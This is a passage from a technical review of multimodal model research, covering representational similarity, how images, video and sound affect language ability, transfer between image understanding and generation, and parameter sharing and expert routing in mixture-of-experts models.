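| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the strictest setting, even a 1 percent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. The low scores in the last row therefore rule out nearly identical distances, but the distances may still be roughly similar across models. More tellingly, the link with capability also weakened as the test became stricter. Better models were more alike in which items they grouped together, but the match between their distances improved much less.

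### Shared effects on output

Two models could arrange their vectors similarly but use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) therefore compares models by how changes to their internal vectors affect their outputs.

For each word *t*, they calculate the direction in which a small change at a given layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

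*v_t* = *J*ᵀ *u_t*

The model uses the vector *u_t* at its output to score the word. The matrix *J* describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Each word then has one vector in each model. Murphy and Brostow fit a rotation that maps one model's vectors as closely as possible onto another's, and test it on words they left out of the fit. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the two sets of vectors already have a similar shape.

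In their main example, they used 1,446 words to fit the rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to Qwen3-VL-2B, which accepts images. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen's internal vectors for the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. The change affected only the part of the image where they added the vector. The tests covered 24 pairs of objects from 12 classes.

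Qwen3-VL had trained on images together with text, so that training could have created the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Vectors from a language model raised the score of the intended class above almost all others, and vectors from the classifiers also steered the language model. The classifiers had never processed text, but people had chosen and named their classes, so their training already sorted images into categories that language uses.

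The finding that a rotation works on new words is compatible with the finding that distances differ, because the studies test different things. Murphy and Brostow test the directions for whole categories such as "dog" and "elephant", which need to match only well enough to change the answer. The other studies compare the vectors of individual images and captions, where the details matter more.

The evidence supports a limited version of the hypothesis. Separately trained vision and language models agree about broad categories and about which things belong together, and a rotation can map the direction for a category from one model to another. However, the models differ in their detailed neighbourhoods and exact distances. The stronger claim, that their representations will become the same as the models grow, has lost support because the trend behind it depends on small collections and may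 have levelled off in recent language models.

### Similarity is not transfer

Most of the comparisons above involve models that trained separately, so no learning could pass between them. Similarity shows that two models learned some of the same structure, each from its own data, but not that training on text would improve the vision model. If the vision model has already learned from images which things belong together, text with the same structure may add nothing. A vision model trained on few images could gain much more, in line with Gupta and colleagues' result that text helped image classification even with one labelled image per class.

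Transfer can also occur without much shared content. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, training on repeated letters lowered the image loss, although the letters contain nothing about the visible world. This happened even when the model used one kind of image vector for understanding and another, from an encoder not trained on captions, for generation. The paper concludes that transfer does not require text and images to start from a shared representation.

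Han and colleagues measured similarity and visual performance in the same models. As they increased the share of reasoning text, the language models' neighbours generally became more like those of three vision models, and scores on visual questions rose. At 100 percent reasoning text, similarity fell but visual scores only levelled off. The change in text could have caused both improvements independently. To show that similarity itself helps, an experiment would need to vary it while keeping the training text the same.

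## What images, video and sound do to language ability

Text improved visual skills in most of the experiments above. Images, video and sound have much smaller effects on language ability, and whether those effects are good or bad varies between studies. Many of the differences are a percent or two, so the choice of baseline can determine whether an effect looks good or bad.

### Raw video and captioned images

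Video without words is a good test of what visual data do to language ability, because adding it leaves the training text unchanged. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video alone slightly lowered perplexity on unseen web text, which is an improvement. Adding captioned web images gave the highest perplexity of all the mixtures. Adding a mixture of video, captioned images and robot navigation data gave slightly higher perplexity than text alone.

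On the private collection of notes, which is less like the training text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone, including the one with video. Visual data may therefore make a model slightly worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The multimodal model did no worse, however, when the team compared dense models at an equal 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its perplexity was 23.7 on the notes and 13.3 on web text, against 23.8 and 13.6 for the text-only model. With mixture-of-experts models, the text-only model did better on web text, at 12.0 against 12.3 for the multimodal one. A text-only model can devote all of its experts to text, which may make it harder to match.

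Since wordless video did so little harm, Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions cause the harm from captioned images. They turned 100,000 samples from each dataset into vectors, averaged the vectors within each dataset, and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the average caption and the average web text. The distance was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for captions of stock photographs and 0.286 for captions written by an AI model. The two more distant sets also gave worse text perplexity, especially on the notes.

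Three datasets are too few to establish a correlation, and the stock photographs differ from the web images in content as well as captions. The comparison between web captions and AI-written ones is more informative because both describe images from the same collection. The AI model had instructions to write one or two dense sentences and never to begin with "A", "An" or "The", which is unusual in English. Its captions harmed language ability more than the web captions did, but improved visual question answering. The explanation also fits the penalty from captions that Liew and colleagues found.

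*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares two ways of training a model on captioned images: having it predict the caption from the image, or having it generate the image. The researchers kept text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of one kind or the other. Perplexity and benchmark scores got slightly worse as the share of captioning data grew. Image generation caused only small fluctuations with no trend, even with four times as many visual tokens as text tokens.

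A larger experiment in the same paper shows no such harm. It trained nine models on 1 trillion tokens each, half of them text. Captioning data ranged from 5 to 45 percent of the tokens across the models, and image generation data made up the rest. Perplexity was 16.05 at the lowest share of captioning and 16.03 at the highest. The 500 billion tokens of ordinary text may have been enough for the models to learn to keep the two styles apart. The test also used only web text, where Tong and colleagues had found the weaker effect.

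### Solid colours and photographs

Captions cannot explain every change in language ability, because some visual tasks involve almost no words. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests a series of these tasks, with images ranging from a single colour to photographs. Each model trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, and the image training mostly consisted of generating images without a prompt. The baseline trained on the same amount of text and no images.

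| Visual data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

The paper concludes that simple visual tasks help language, while complex ones compete with it for capacity. But the harm is very small. The increase of 0.075 is only 0.4 percent of 19.27, the perplexity of a model in the same paper that saw 100 billion text tokens as part of a larger mixture. All runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much results vary by chance. The nine mixtures above differed by up to 0.08 with no clear pattern, so the increases for video and photographs could be due to chance. The improvements from solid colours and noise are more than twice as large, so they are less likely to be.

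A solid-colour image contains only three numbers, for red, green and blue. It has no facts about the world or about grammar for a language model to learn.

Longer training probably doesn't explain the benefit, because the control described earlier, which set the second modality's loss weight to zero, closely matched the ordinary baseline. The benefit therefore seems to require learning the image task.

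The capacity explanation cannot account for an improvement over text alone, just as it could not for text made of repeated letters. "Complexity" is also an unclear measure, since random noise is highly unpredictable and still helped. Noise and solid colours are alike in that a network can learn very little from either.

Perhaps the image loss changes how the shared layers learn, much as regularisation does. The size of the benefit depended heavily on technical details unrelated to what the pictures showed. It was 0.266 with raw pixels but 0.024 when the model generated vectors from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). When text and images shared all their weights, including the feed-forward layers, the same solid-colour images raised perplexity by 0.272.

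The improvement counts as positive transfer, but it cannot come from visual knowledge, so small gains elsewhere may not come from it either. Tong and colleagues' video may have taught their model something useful for language, or it may have had the same nonspecific effect as a blank image. Training with blank images in place of the video would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Parity claims from developers

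Developers of commercial models have reported that they can add images and sound without weakening language ability. The most detailed comparison is in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video, and replies in text or speech. The team compared three models with 30 billion parameters each, of which about 3 billion are active per token: one for text, one for vision and one for all four kinds of input. The combined model used the same text and visual data as the other two, with the same learning-rate schedule and number of passes over each modality. It was also trained on audio.

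These were base models, which had not yet had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. On 13 text benchmarks, the combined model scored higher than the text-only model on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Its largest loss was one point, and its largest gain was 4.3 points, on a coding test. Xu and colleagues conclude that images and sound neither damaged nor measurably improved language ability. They also found that adding audio improved some visual scores, including MMMU, which rose from 57.2 to 59.3.

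The results are less favourable for the finished assistants and for the successor model, whose scores the Qwen team (2026) published in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*.

| Multimodal model | Text benchmarks | Higher than baseline | Equal | Lower | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, base model | 13 | 7 | 1 | 5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, Instruct | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, Thinking | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 | −3.7 |
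| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 | −1.4 |

The Instruct version of Qwen3-Omni scored 76.0 on a test of logic puzzles, compared with 90.0 for the text-only assistant. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, scored 73.7 on a mathematics competition, compared with 85.0 for its text-only counterpart. These results are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of the text abilities as on a par. But the models were carefully matched only in pretraining. Post-training for Qwen3-Omni covered images, video and audio as well as text, and the text-only assistants may have been post-trained differently. The results therefore show that users who chose the multimodal assistant lost performance on these tests, but not that images or sound caused the loss.

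Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and its baseline can both process images. The Qwen team calls the baseline a text-only counterpart, but the same report lists its scores on visual tests. The comparison therefore mainly concerns the addition of sound, which made up nearly half of the roughly 4 trillion tokens in the main stage of multimodal pretraining. Most losses were under three points, and the largest was on a test of reasoning over long documents, from 62.0 to 57.0. The score on one test of instruction following rose from 51.1 to 52.6, which the Qwen team attributes to post-training. Adding sound therefore seems to do little harm to language ability, and Khandelwal and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of audio on text.

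Both Qwen models started from a language model already trained on text, as do models built with LLaVA, a widely used late-fusion recipe that tunes the combined model on instructions about images. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ratzlaff and colleagues found in 2025 that this tuning weakened mathematical reasoning in some models but improved commonsense reasoning. The effect also differed between the two starting language models, Vicuna and Mistral. For another family of models, Dai and colleagues had reported gains in mathematics and coding. The effect of visual tuning on mathematics therefore varies, presumably with the starting model and what else is in the tuning data.

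### How images improved a text-only task

Buzeta and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a task that requires looking up information in a long text. The text lists which foods people like and which cities they live in. To name the city of the person who likes a certain food, the model has to find the person first and then the city. They tested three generations of Qwen models, with up to 400 people in the text.

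| Generation | Language model | Version with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

The versions with vision did better in the two later generations, although the task has no images. Released models can differ in many ways besides vision, so Buzeta and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small 12-layer transformer.

In their version, the network reads a list of coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle. It then reads which item belongs to each shape, and must name the item that belongs to "red". The network trained on lists of up to eight objects until it solved them perfectly, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent on longer lists of up to 32 objects.

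The team then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, and finally with a mix of 80 percent text and 20 percent images. The training lists still never had more than eight objects, but average accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5 percent.

The explanation is how the network binds items, or tracks what belongs with what. It can bind by position, using the fact that red was in the first pair to find the answer. Or it can bind by content, matching "red" to "circle" and "circle" to its item, which works for a list of any length. To find out which method the network used, Buzeta and colleagues built pairs of inputs for which the two methods give different answers, then copied internal activations from one run into the other and checked which answer resulted. In its last layer, the text-only network relied almost entirely on position, while the network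 that had trained on images relied mainly on content.

Images plausibly cause this change because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so the network can't rely on its location to answer the question and has to match by content. It kept doing so when it returned to text. In all three generations of Qwen, the version with vision also relied more on content relative to position. The difference was largest in Qwen3, which had gained the most on the retrieval task.

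An image also takes up many more tokens than a written pair, so the network might have improved by getting used to longer sequences. To test this, the team spread out the written pairs by inserting meaningless tokens that the network could not attend to. The text-only network then reached 57.5 percent, which was almost two-thirds of the gain from images. The remaining gap of 12 points is less than twice its standard error, if the runs are independent. But when both networks had the meaningless tokens, the one trained on images reached 83.6 percent, 26 points more than the text-only network, so longer sequences do not account for the whole effect.

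Unlike the gain from solid colours, this one has an identifiable mechanism, which is useful well beyond images but does not consist of knowledge about the visual world. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that written lists that break the link between position and answer might teach the same method without pictures. Ordinary prose is much less regular than their lists, so a large language model has less of this shortcut to unlearn.

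### Why the studies disagree

The largest differences come from whether visual data are added to the text or replace some of it. In the 1-trillion-token mixtures from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, perplexity was 15.48 with 900 billion tokens of text, 15.98 with 500 billion and 19.27 with 100 billion. Even the first increase, of 0.50, is nearly twice the largest change from adding solid-colour images to a fixed amount of text.

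Caption style is the next most important factor. It can explain why captioned images did worse than raw video in Tong and colleagues' experiments, and why a model that writes captions may lose a little language ability when one that generates images does not. The Qwen models learn to write about images rather than generate them, so their results don't show how image generation affects language. Experiments that did test this found an effect close to zero.

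Whether images enter as continuous vectors or as discrete codes seems to matter less. Khandelwal and colleagues, who estimated that images interfere with text, used discrete codes, while the studies that found little or no harm mostly used continuous vectors. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* repeats its main comparisons with discrete codes and again finds that image generation has almost no effect on language. The results more likely differ because of the architectural difference mentioned earlier, shared experts in one case and separate feed-forward layers in the other.

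A model that has already learned language can also lose skills that its new training data doesn't exercise, whatever the modality of that data. About a quarter of the tokens in Qwen3-Omni's main multimodal stage were ordinary text, which would help preserve those skills. Image instructions with little mathematics would not help preserve mathematical reasoning. A model trained from random weights on all modalities at once has no earlier skills to lose.

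Finally, the tests differ in what they can detect. Perplexity on web text averages over millions of ordinary words, few of which depend on finding one item in a list of hundreds. Such an average could almost completely hide the improvement in retrieval that Buzeta and colleagues measured and the better scores on written spatial puzzles in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A model can also lose ten points on competition mathematics while its perplexity stays the same.

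## How image understanding and image generation affect each other

A unified model learns to turn pictures into text (image understanding) and text into pictures (image generation). Training on one task could improve or harm the other.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) × p(text)

A captioning model estimates p(text | image), an image generator estimates p(image | text), and a language model estimates p(text). In principle, Bayes' rule makes it possible to caption pictures using only a perfect image generator and a perfect language model. But ordinary training doesn't make a network apply this rule.

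The tasks also need different information. A model can ignore the fur, the shadows and the grass when it answers whether a picture contains a dog, but it has to produce all of them to generate the picture. Features that work well for answering questions may leave out details that generation requires, and learning those details may take up capacity without improving the answers.

### Adding one kind of data to the other

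*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured transfer in both directions. The researchers held one task at 50 billion tokens while adding as much as 200 billion tokens of the other. With more understanding data, generated images matched their prompts better, and the denoising loss fell both with and without a prompt. More generation data had no clear effect on understanding, just as it had none on language. The same pattern appeared with raw pixels, with separate encoders for the two tasks, and with discrete image codes.

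A difference in testing might explain why understanding data improved generation but generation data did not improve understanding. The researchers tested generation straight after pretraining, but tested understanding only after further training on instruction examples. If generation data had improved a model's understanding during pretraining, the other models could have caught up during this later stage. Exposure to more photographs cannot explain the result, because both tasks drew on the same collection of about 350 million captioned photographs, and extra data for either task showed the model more of them.

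*UMM-JEPA* (2026) reviews other controlled studies and describes the same asymmetry, with exceptions that depend on the task. One exception is *UnifiedVisual* (2025), which held understanding data at 120,000 examples and added generation data. Scores rose steadily on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

### Removing one concept from one task

Photographs mix so many concepts that a sweep cannot show which knowledge transfers. The *Towards Physics* team therefore used CLEVR, a system for rendering simple 3D scenes. They made about a million scenes, each with one to seven objects in a range of colours and shapes. Every picture came with two captions and one to three questions. Because the software records the properties of each object, the researchers could remove a concept from one task and keep it in the other. For the colour yellow, they compared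 four models:

| Model | Yellow in generation training | Yellow in understanding training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding only | No | Yes |
| Generation only | Yes | No |
| Control | No | No |

They then gave the models 100 prompts that asked for a yellow object, or 100 questions whose answer was "yellow". A separate vision-language model judged the drawings. If the understanding-only model draws yellow objects more often than the control does, knowledge has passed from understanding to generation. They repeated this for other colours and for shapes, spatial relations (such as "behind and to the right"), size and number of objects.

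| Concept | Understanding to generation | Generation to understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | None |
| Shape | None | None |
| Spatial relation | Some | None |
| Size | Some | None |
| Count | Some | Slight |

A model that had learned about yellow only from captions and questions did no better at drawing it than a model that had never encountered yellow. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites a similar gap in the other direction, called modal aphasia, in which models learn to reproduce pictures accurately but cannot reliably recall their content in words.

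Relations, size and count may transfer more easily than color because they rearrange things the model can already draw. A model that draws cubes and spheres in many positions mainly has to learn which position "behind and to the right" refers to, whereas a yellow surface is a new kind of output for it.

The result for relations is also less secure than the others. The paper's main text says the researchers checked their text filter against the recorded scene data for colour, shape, size and count, but does not mention relations. An appendix, however, says they removed every matching scene. If some pictures showing the withheld arrangement stayed in generation training under captions that did not mention it, the model was trained to draw it after all. The slight transfer for count could be chance, since with 100 test items the difference between two models has a standard error of up to seven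 percentage points.

### A head start from generation

The researchers next took the models that lacked a colour or shape and trained them for another 2,000 steps on data that included it, testing them every 200 steps. Models that had previously generated the colour or shape learned to recognise it faster than the control. Averaged over these tests, their accuracy was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than the control's. Earlier training in understanding gave no such advantage in drawing colours and only a small one in drawing shapes.

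Generation training had therefore taught the model something useful, even though the model could not immediately use it to answer questions. The paper's explanation is that generation makes a network represent fine visual detail, which it can then quickly connect to words. But the control had never seen yellow in any picture, so the advantage might come from seeing yellow objects rather than from drawing them. Training a model on yellow pictures without having it generate them would distinguish between the two explanations.

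Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniTaskonomy* that the order of training matters. They trained BAGEL, an existing unified model, on the same puzzle in two forms. The model received an image cut into shuffled patches and had to either produce the restored image or state the correct patch order in text. They kept the number of text-answer examples at 1,000 while increasing the number of image-answer examples.

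Accuracy on the text version rose consistently with more image examples only when BAGEL trained on the image examples first and that training updated weights shared by both tasks. Mixing image and text examples from the start gave weaker or less stable gains. In a second puzzle, sorting views by zoom level, 100,000 image examples followed by 1,000 text answers worked about as well as 10,000 text answers alone. The data sweeps above mixed both tasks throughout pretraining, which may be one reason they showed no benefit from generation. But BAGEL had already finished pretraining, so the best order for a new model could be different.

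Ge and colleagues also trained BAGEL on 19 image-to-image tasks, one at a time, and then on 50,000 ordinary instruction examples. Of the 19 visual abilities they tested with more than 100 questions each, five improved significantly after at least one task. Predicting depth raised accuracy on 3D relations by 3.6 points, and marking object locations raised counting accuracy by 2.5 points. No task improved reading text or judging appearance. Across 133 pairs of tasks, gains were generally larger where the two tasks' gradients agreed more, with a correlation of 0.53.

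Even if nothing transferred, these 361 comparisons would produce about 18 false positives at the 5 percent threshold. Twelve of the 19 tasks improved counting and twelve improved 3D relations, more than chance would normally produce. But every comparison used the same baseline, so an unusually low baseline score would make many tasks look helpful. Some of the benefit also doesn't seem specific to the training task. Filling in missing parts of an image improved the ordering of image regions by 7.2 points, slightly more than the 6.8 points from the jigsaw task.

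### Tasks that need the same knowledge

Generation helps understanding more clearly when both tasks depend on the same specialised knowledge. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on geometry problems alone and another on the same problems plus examples of drawing and editing geometric diagrams. A third model received the drawing examples as description tasks, so it saw the same diagrams but produced only text.

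| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| Problems and descriptions | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| Problems and drawing | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 | 69.1 |

About half of the average gain comes from describing the diagrams, so roughly the other half comes from learning to draw them. In two other areas, both tasks improved. Joint training on icons and the code that draws them raised the score for writing the code from 80.6 to 81.7 and for producing the picture from 80.2 to 86.5. With 3D scenes, the average over nine tests of spatial understanding rose from 57.2 to 59.0, and the model also predicted unseen views more accurately.

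With general data, the direction of transfer depended on which weights the tasks shared. When text and all image tokens used the same weights, adding generation raised the score on spatial and other vision-centric questions from 60.7 to 61.8, but adding understanding lowered the quality of generated images from 7.05 to 5.92 on a measure that predicts human preferences. When image tokens had their own weights, trained from scratch, adding generation instead lowered the score on general image questions from 64.2 to 61.6, while adding understanding raised the score for matching images to prompts from 57.6 to 63.5.

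Wu and colleagues suggest that one task comes to dominate the shared weights and the other then acts mostly as a regulariser. Pretrained language weights favour understanding and new image weights favour generation, so the asymmetry in the data sweeps is not a fixed property of the two tasks.

### A mixture with little generation data

If image generation benefits from other training data but does little to improve other abilities, a developer can give it a smaller share of the training data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this in runs of 1 trillion tokens with 70 percent text. The model trained on the best mixture, with 25 percent understanding data and 5 percent generation data, averaged 38.5 on visual questions and 0.237 on GenEval. With those two shares reversed, the scores were 36.8 and 0.204, even though that model had five times as much generation data.

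The team then trained two mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each.

| Measure | 50% text, 25% understanding, 25% generation | 70% text, 25% understanding, 5% generation |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity (lower is better) | 11.97 | 11.67 |
| Language benchmarks | 52.9 | 54.3 |
| Visual questions | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| GenEval | 0.467 | 0.482 |
| Detailed prompts | 0.676 | 0.689 |
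| Denoising loss (lower is better) | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| FID (lower is better) | 5.131 | 5.234 |

The second model followed prompts slightly better with a fifth of the generation data. Its denoising loss and FID, which depend more on the images themselves, were slightly worse. The paper therefore recommends adding more generation data late in pretraining.

This comparison replaces 400 billion generation tokens with text and keeps the amount of understanding data the same, so it does not test whether understanding helps generation. It shows that the generation tokens improved prompt-following only slightly, and that text improved most of these measures more.

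### Does text hinder image generation?

The text-to-vision transfer coefficient of −0.583 from Khandelwal and colleagues combines image understanding and generation. When they fitted the two tasks separately, the coefficient was +0.400 for understanding (measured by the loss on caption words) and −0.716 for generation (measured by the loss on image codes). In the earlier example of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, these coefficients would make the vision data equivalent to 144 billion tokens for understanding but only 52 billion for generation.

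The negative coefficient measures the effect of ordinary text, so it does not contradict the finding that understanding data improve generation. Khandelwal and colleagues put the image first in half of their vision examples and the caption first in the other half, so their runs could not show how one visual task affects the other.

It does conflict with the finding that added text lowers the denoising loss. Besides the differences in architecture and loss discussed earlier, the fitting method may contribute to this conflict. The separate fits changed the transfer coefficients and the constants A, B and E, but not the coefficient for shared capacity. If generation loses more capacity to text than understanding does, that lost capacity could appear as negative transfer in the fit. The paper gives no error ranges for the separate coefficients.

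In the same example, text reduces the data term of the caption loss by about 17 percent, but the loss of shared capacity raises the size term by about 55 percent. The net effect depends on how large the two terms are, so +0.400 does not mean that text lowers the caption loss overall.

### Do shared experts mean shared knowledge?

Tong and colleagues recorded how often the router in a mixture-of-experts model chose each expert when the model captioned images and when it generated them. The two sets of rates had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. They conclude that the model had learned one visual representation for both tasks.

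However, the router may only be separating images from text. It selects experts based on a token's vector, and in this model the image vectors for both tasks come from the same encoder. Most experts mainly processed text, so the router would rarely select them in either visual task, and that alone would raise the correlation.

Other results show that training on one task may not help with another, even when both use the same weights. In the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, text and images interfere although they use almost the same experts. In the synthetic scenes, image tokens passed through the same feed-forward layers for both understanding and generation, but learning to recognise yellow did not enable the model to draw it. A more direct test would be to switch off the experts most important for recognising a concept and check whether the model can still draw it.

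## Which parameters to share and when to bring the modalities together

Two tasks that share weights can interfere with each other and do not necessarily help each other. Developers can limit the interference by choosing which weights text and images share, and whether the network sees images from the start or only after it has learned language.

### Separating parts of the transformer

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares five designs, each trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens. The designs differ in whether they share or duplicate the feed-forward layers, the attention layers and the final normalisation, which rescales each vector just before the output. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers used trivial data, namely solid-colour images and text made of repeated letters. The best design's gains are identical to those in the earlier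 experiments with this kind of data, so for each measurement the researchers seem to have paired one trivial modality with ordinary data in the other.

The table shows the change relative to a model trained on one modality alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Components with separate weights | Text perplexity | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
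| Feed-forward layers and final normalisation | smaller gain | smaller gain |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| All three | about 0 | about 0 |

Sharing the feed-forward layers hurt performance, while sharing attention helped. The paper attributes this to feed-forward layers doing work specific to each modality, whereas shared attention lets the model use information from one modality when processing the other. But the design with separate attention also stopped text and image tokens from attending to each other, so it changed two things at once. Most of the images had no captions, so they could have given the model little information about the text. The benefit therefore probably came from training the same attention weights on both modalities. The remaining gain of 0.045 could be due to chance, because it is small and every run used the same random seed.

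The paper attributes the harm in the fully shared design to competition for capacity. That is hard to believe for solid colours, which a network can represent with very few parameters. More likely, the two modalities pull the same feed-forward weights in different directions. Gradient surgery tries to correct this conflict during training, and Uni-X avoids it by separating whole layers. The image loss also has three times the weight of the text loss, which would make the image modality's pull stronger.

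Separate feed-forward layers add to the total number of parameters but not to the computation per token.

### Separation or simply more parameters?

Tong and colleagues tested similar changes on ordinary text and photographs. They started with a fully shared model and improved it one step at a time, keeping the data and the amount of computation the same.

| Design | Text perplexity | Score on detailed image prompts |
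|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a better image encoder | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Separate feed-forward layers also help with real data. In a longer comparison on about a trillion tokens, they improved text perplexity, image generation and visual question answering.

The mixture of experts brought a much larger gain, but part of that gain may come from size, since the standard version has 13.5 billion parameters in total. In the comparison at equal computation described earlier, switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts lowered perplexity on web text by 1.6 for the text-only model and by 1.0 for the multimodal one. The text-only model gained more even though it has no second modality to interfere with it, so most of the improvement in text seems to come from having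 more parameters.

Other results support this. When Tong and colleagues kept 16 experts active and increased the total from 32 to 1,008, text and image generation both kept improving. When a router chose the other experts, reserving one for text and one for images lowered perplexity only from 14.80 to 14.79. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a dense model with 3.5 billion parameters came close to a mixture of experts with 13.5 billion, with a perplexity of 12.14 against 11.97. The dense model used more than twice as many parameters per token, so the mixture of experts reached that level with less computation per token.

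The number of parameters explains only part of the improvement. With the total fixed at 13.5 billion, dividing the same weights into smaller experts also improved performance on both modalities, up to a point. Tong and colleagues' mixture of experts also did better than a Mixture of Transformers, which gives each modality its own attention and feed-forward weights.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* likewise found that a learned router did better than a fixed rule that sends text to one feed-forward network and images to another. But the learned version had eight experts and the fixed version appears to have had only two, so size may again account for part of the difference. A fairer test would compare Tong and colleagues' smallest mixture, which has 32 experts, with the model that has two separate feed-forward networks, because both have 2.3 billion parameters in total.

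### Whether experts specialise by modality

If a mixture of experts reduces interference by keeping text and images apart, its router should send them to different experts. Tong and colleagues called an expert a text expert if the router sent it text tokens more than three times as often as image tokens, and a vision expert if the reverse was true. Text experts dominated the early layers of their model, while later layers had more vision experts and more experts that served both.

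*MoEMB* (2026), which studies a model that converts text, images and video into vectors for search, also found the strongest separation in the early layers. The separation faded with depth and returned in the last layer. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* describes the same pattern.

By contrast, the routers of Khandelwal and colleagues hardly separated the modalities. Text and images in their largest model scored 0.003 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions over the experts to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The vision and audio losses fell predictably as each modality got more data, and they take this as a sign that the router isolates the modalities, but the routing measurements contradict that.

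| Study | Experts per layer | Used per token | Separation by modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 256 | 16 | Strong |
| *MoEMB* | 256 | 8 | Strong in early layers |
| *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* | 8 | 1 | Strong in first and last layers |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 16 | 2, plus one shared by all | Almost none |

The number of experts does not explain the difference, since a model with only eight showed clear separation. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect the cause is load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. But two of the studies that found separation used load balancing too.

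The way developers apply load balancing may matter. If the router must spread tokens evenly across experts within small batches that contain mostly one modality, every modality has to use all the experts. If it only has to spread them evenly across a mixed batch, image tokens can go to the experts that text leaves idle. Varying only the size and content of the batch would test this explanation.

### Switching experts off

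A model may often send image tokens to an expert without needing that expert to process images. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* by switching off experts in three released models: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL and Google's Gemma-4.

The number of specialised experts found in Qwen3-VL depends on how they are counted. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) identified 462 experts that received at most 5 percent of their tokens from text. But prompts with images contain far more image tokens than text tokens, so even an expert that received the same share of each would process mostly image tokens. Ge and colleagues corrected for this by calling an expert vision-exclusive if image tokens were routed to it at more than ten times the rate of text tokens, and at a higher rate than under even routing.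 By this definition, 727 of the model's 6,144 experts are vision-exclusive.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on five tests of visual understanding.

| Model | Vision-exclusive experts | After removing them | After silencing all experts for image tokens | After silencing all experts for text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.8% | −0.8 | −3.0 | −45 |
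| Kimi-VL | 8.7% | +1.8 | −2.0 | −37 |
| Gemma-4 | 3.2% | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37 |

Removing the vision-exclusive experts made little difference in any model. In Qwen3-VL, removing the same number of experts at random did more harm, lowering the score by 2.4 points. Each test had only 120 questions, so small differences may be chance, but the losses from silencing experts for text tokens are far too large to be. Reading text in pictures was an exception, as it got worse in all three models when image tokens passed through no experts.

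The experts that mattered most in Qwen3-VL served both modalities. Switching off 424 of them for text tokens alone lowered accuracy on eight image tests by 30 points and on a text-only science test by 22. This is evidence that visual question answering and text tasks depend on some of the same weights. But the image tests also require the model to understand a question and choose an answer in words, so the shared ability may be language rather than vision.

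Load balancing created most of the vision-exclusive experts in Kimi-VL. The model adds a learned correction to the router's scores to spread work evenly across experts. When Ge and colleagues removed this correction, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53 without a clear change in accuracy. A router can therefore separate text and images for reasons unrelated to interference.

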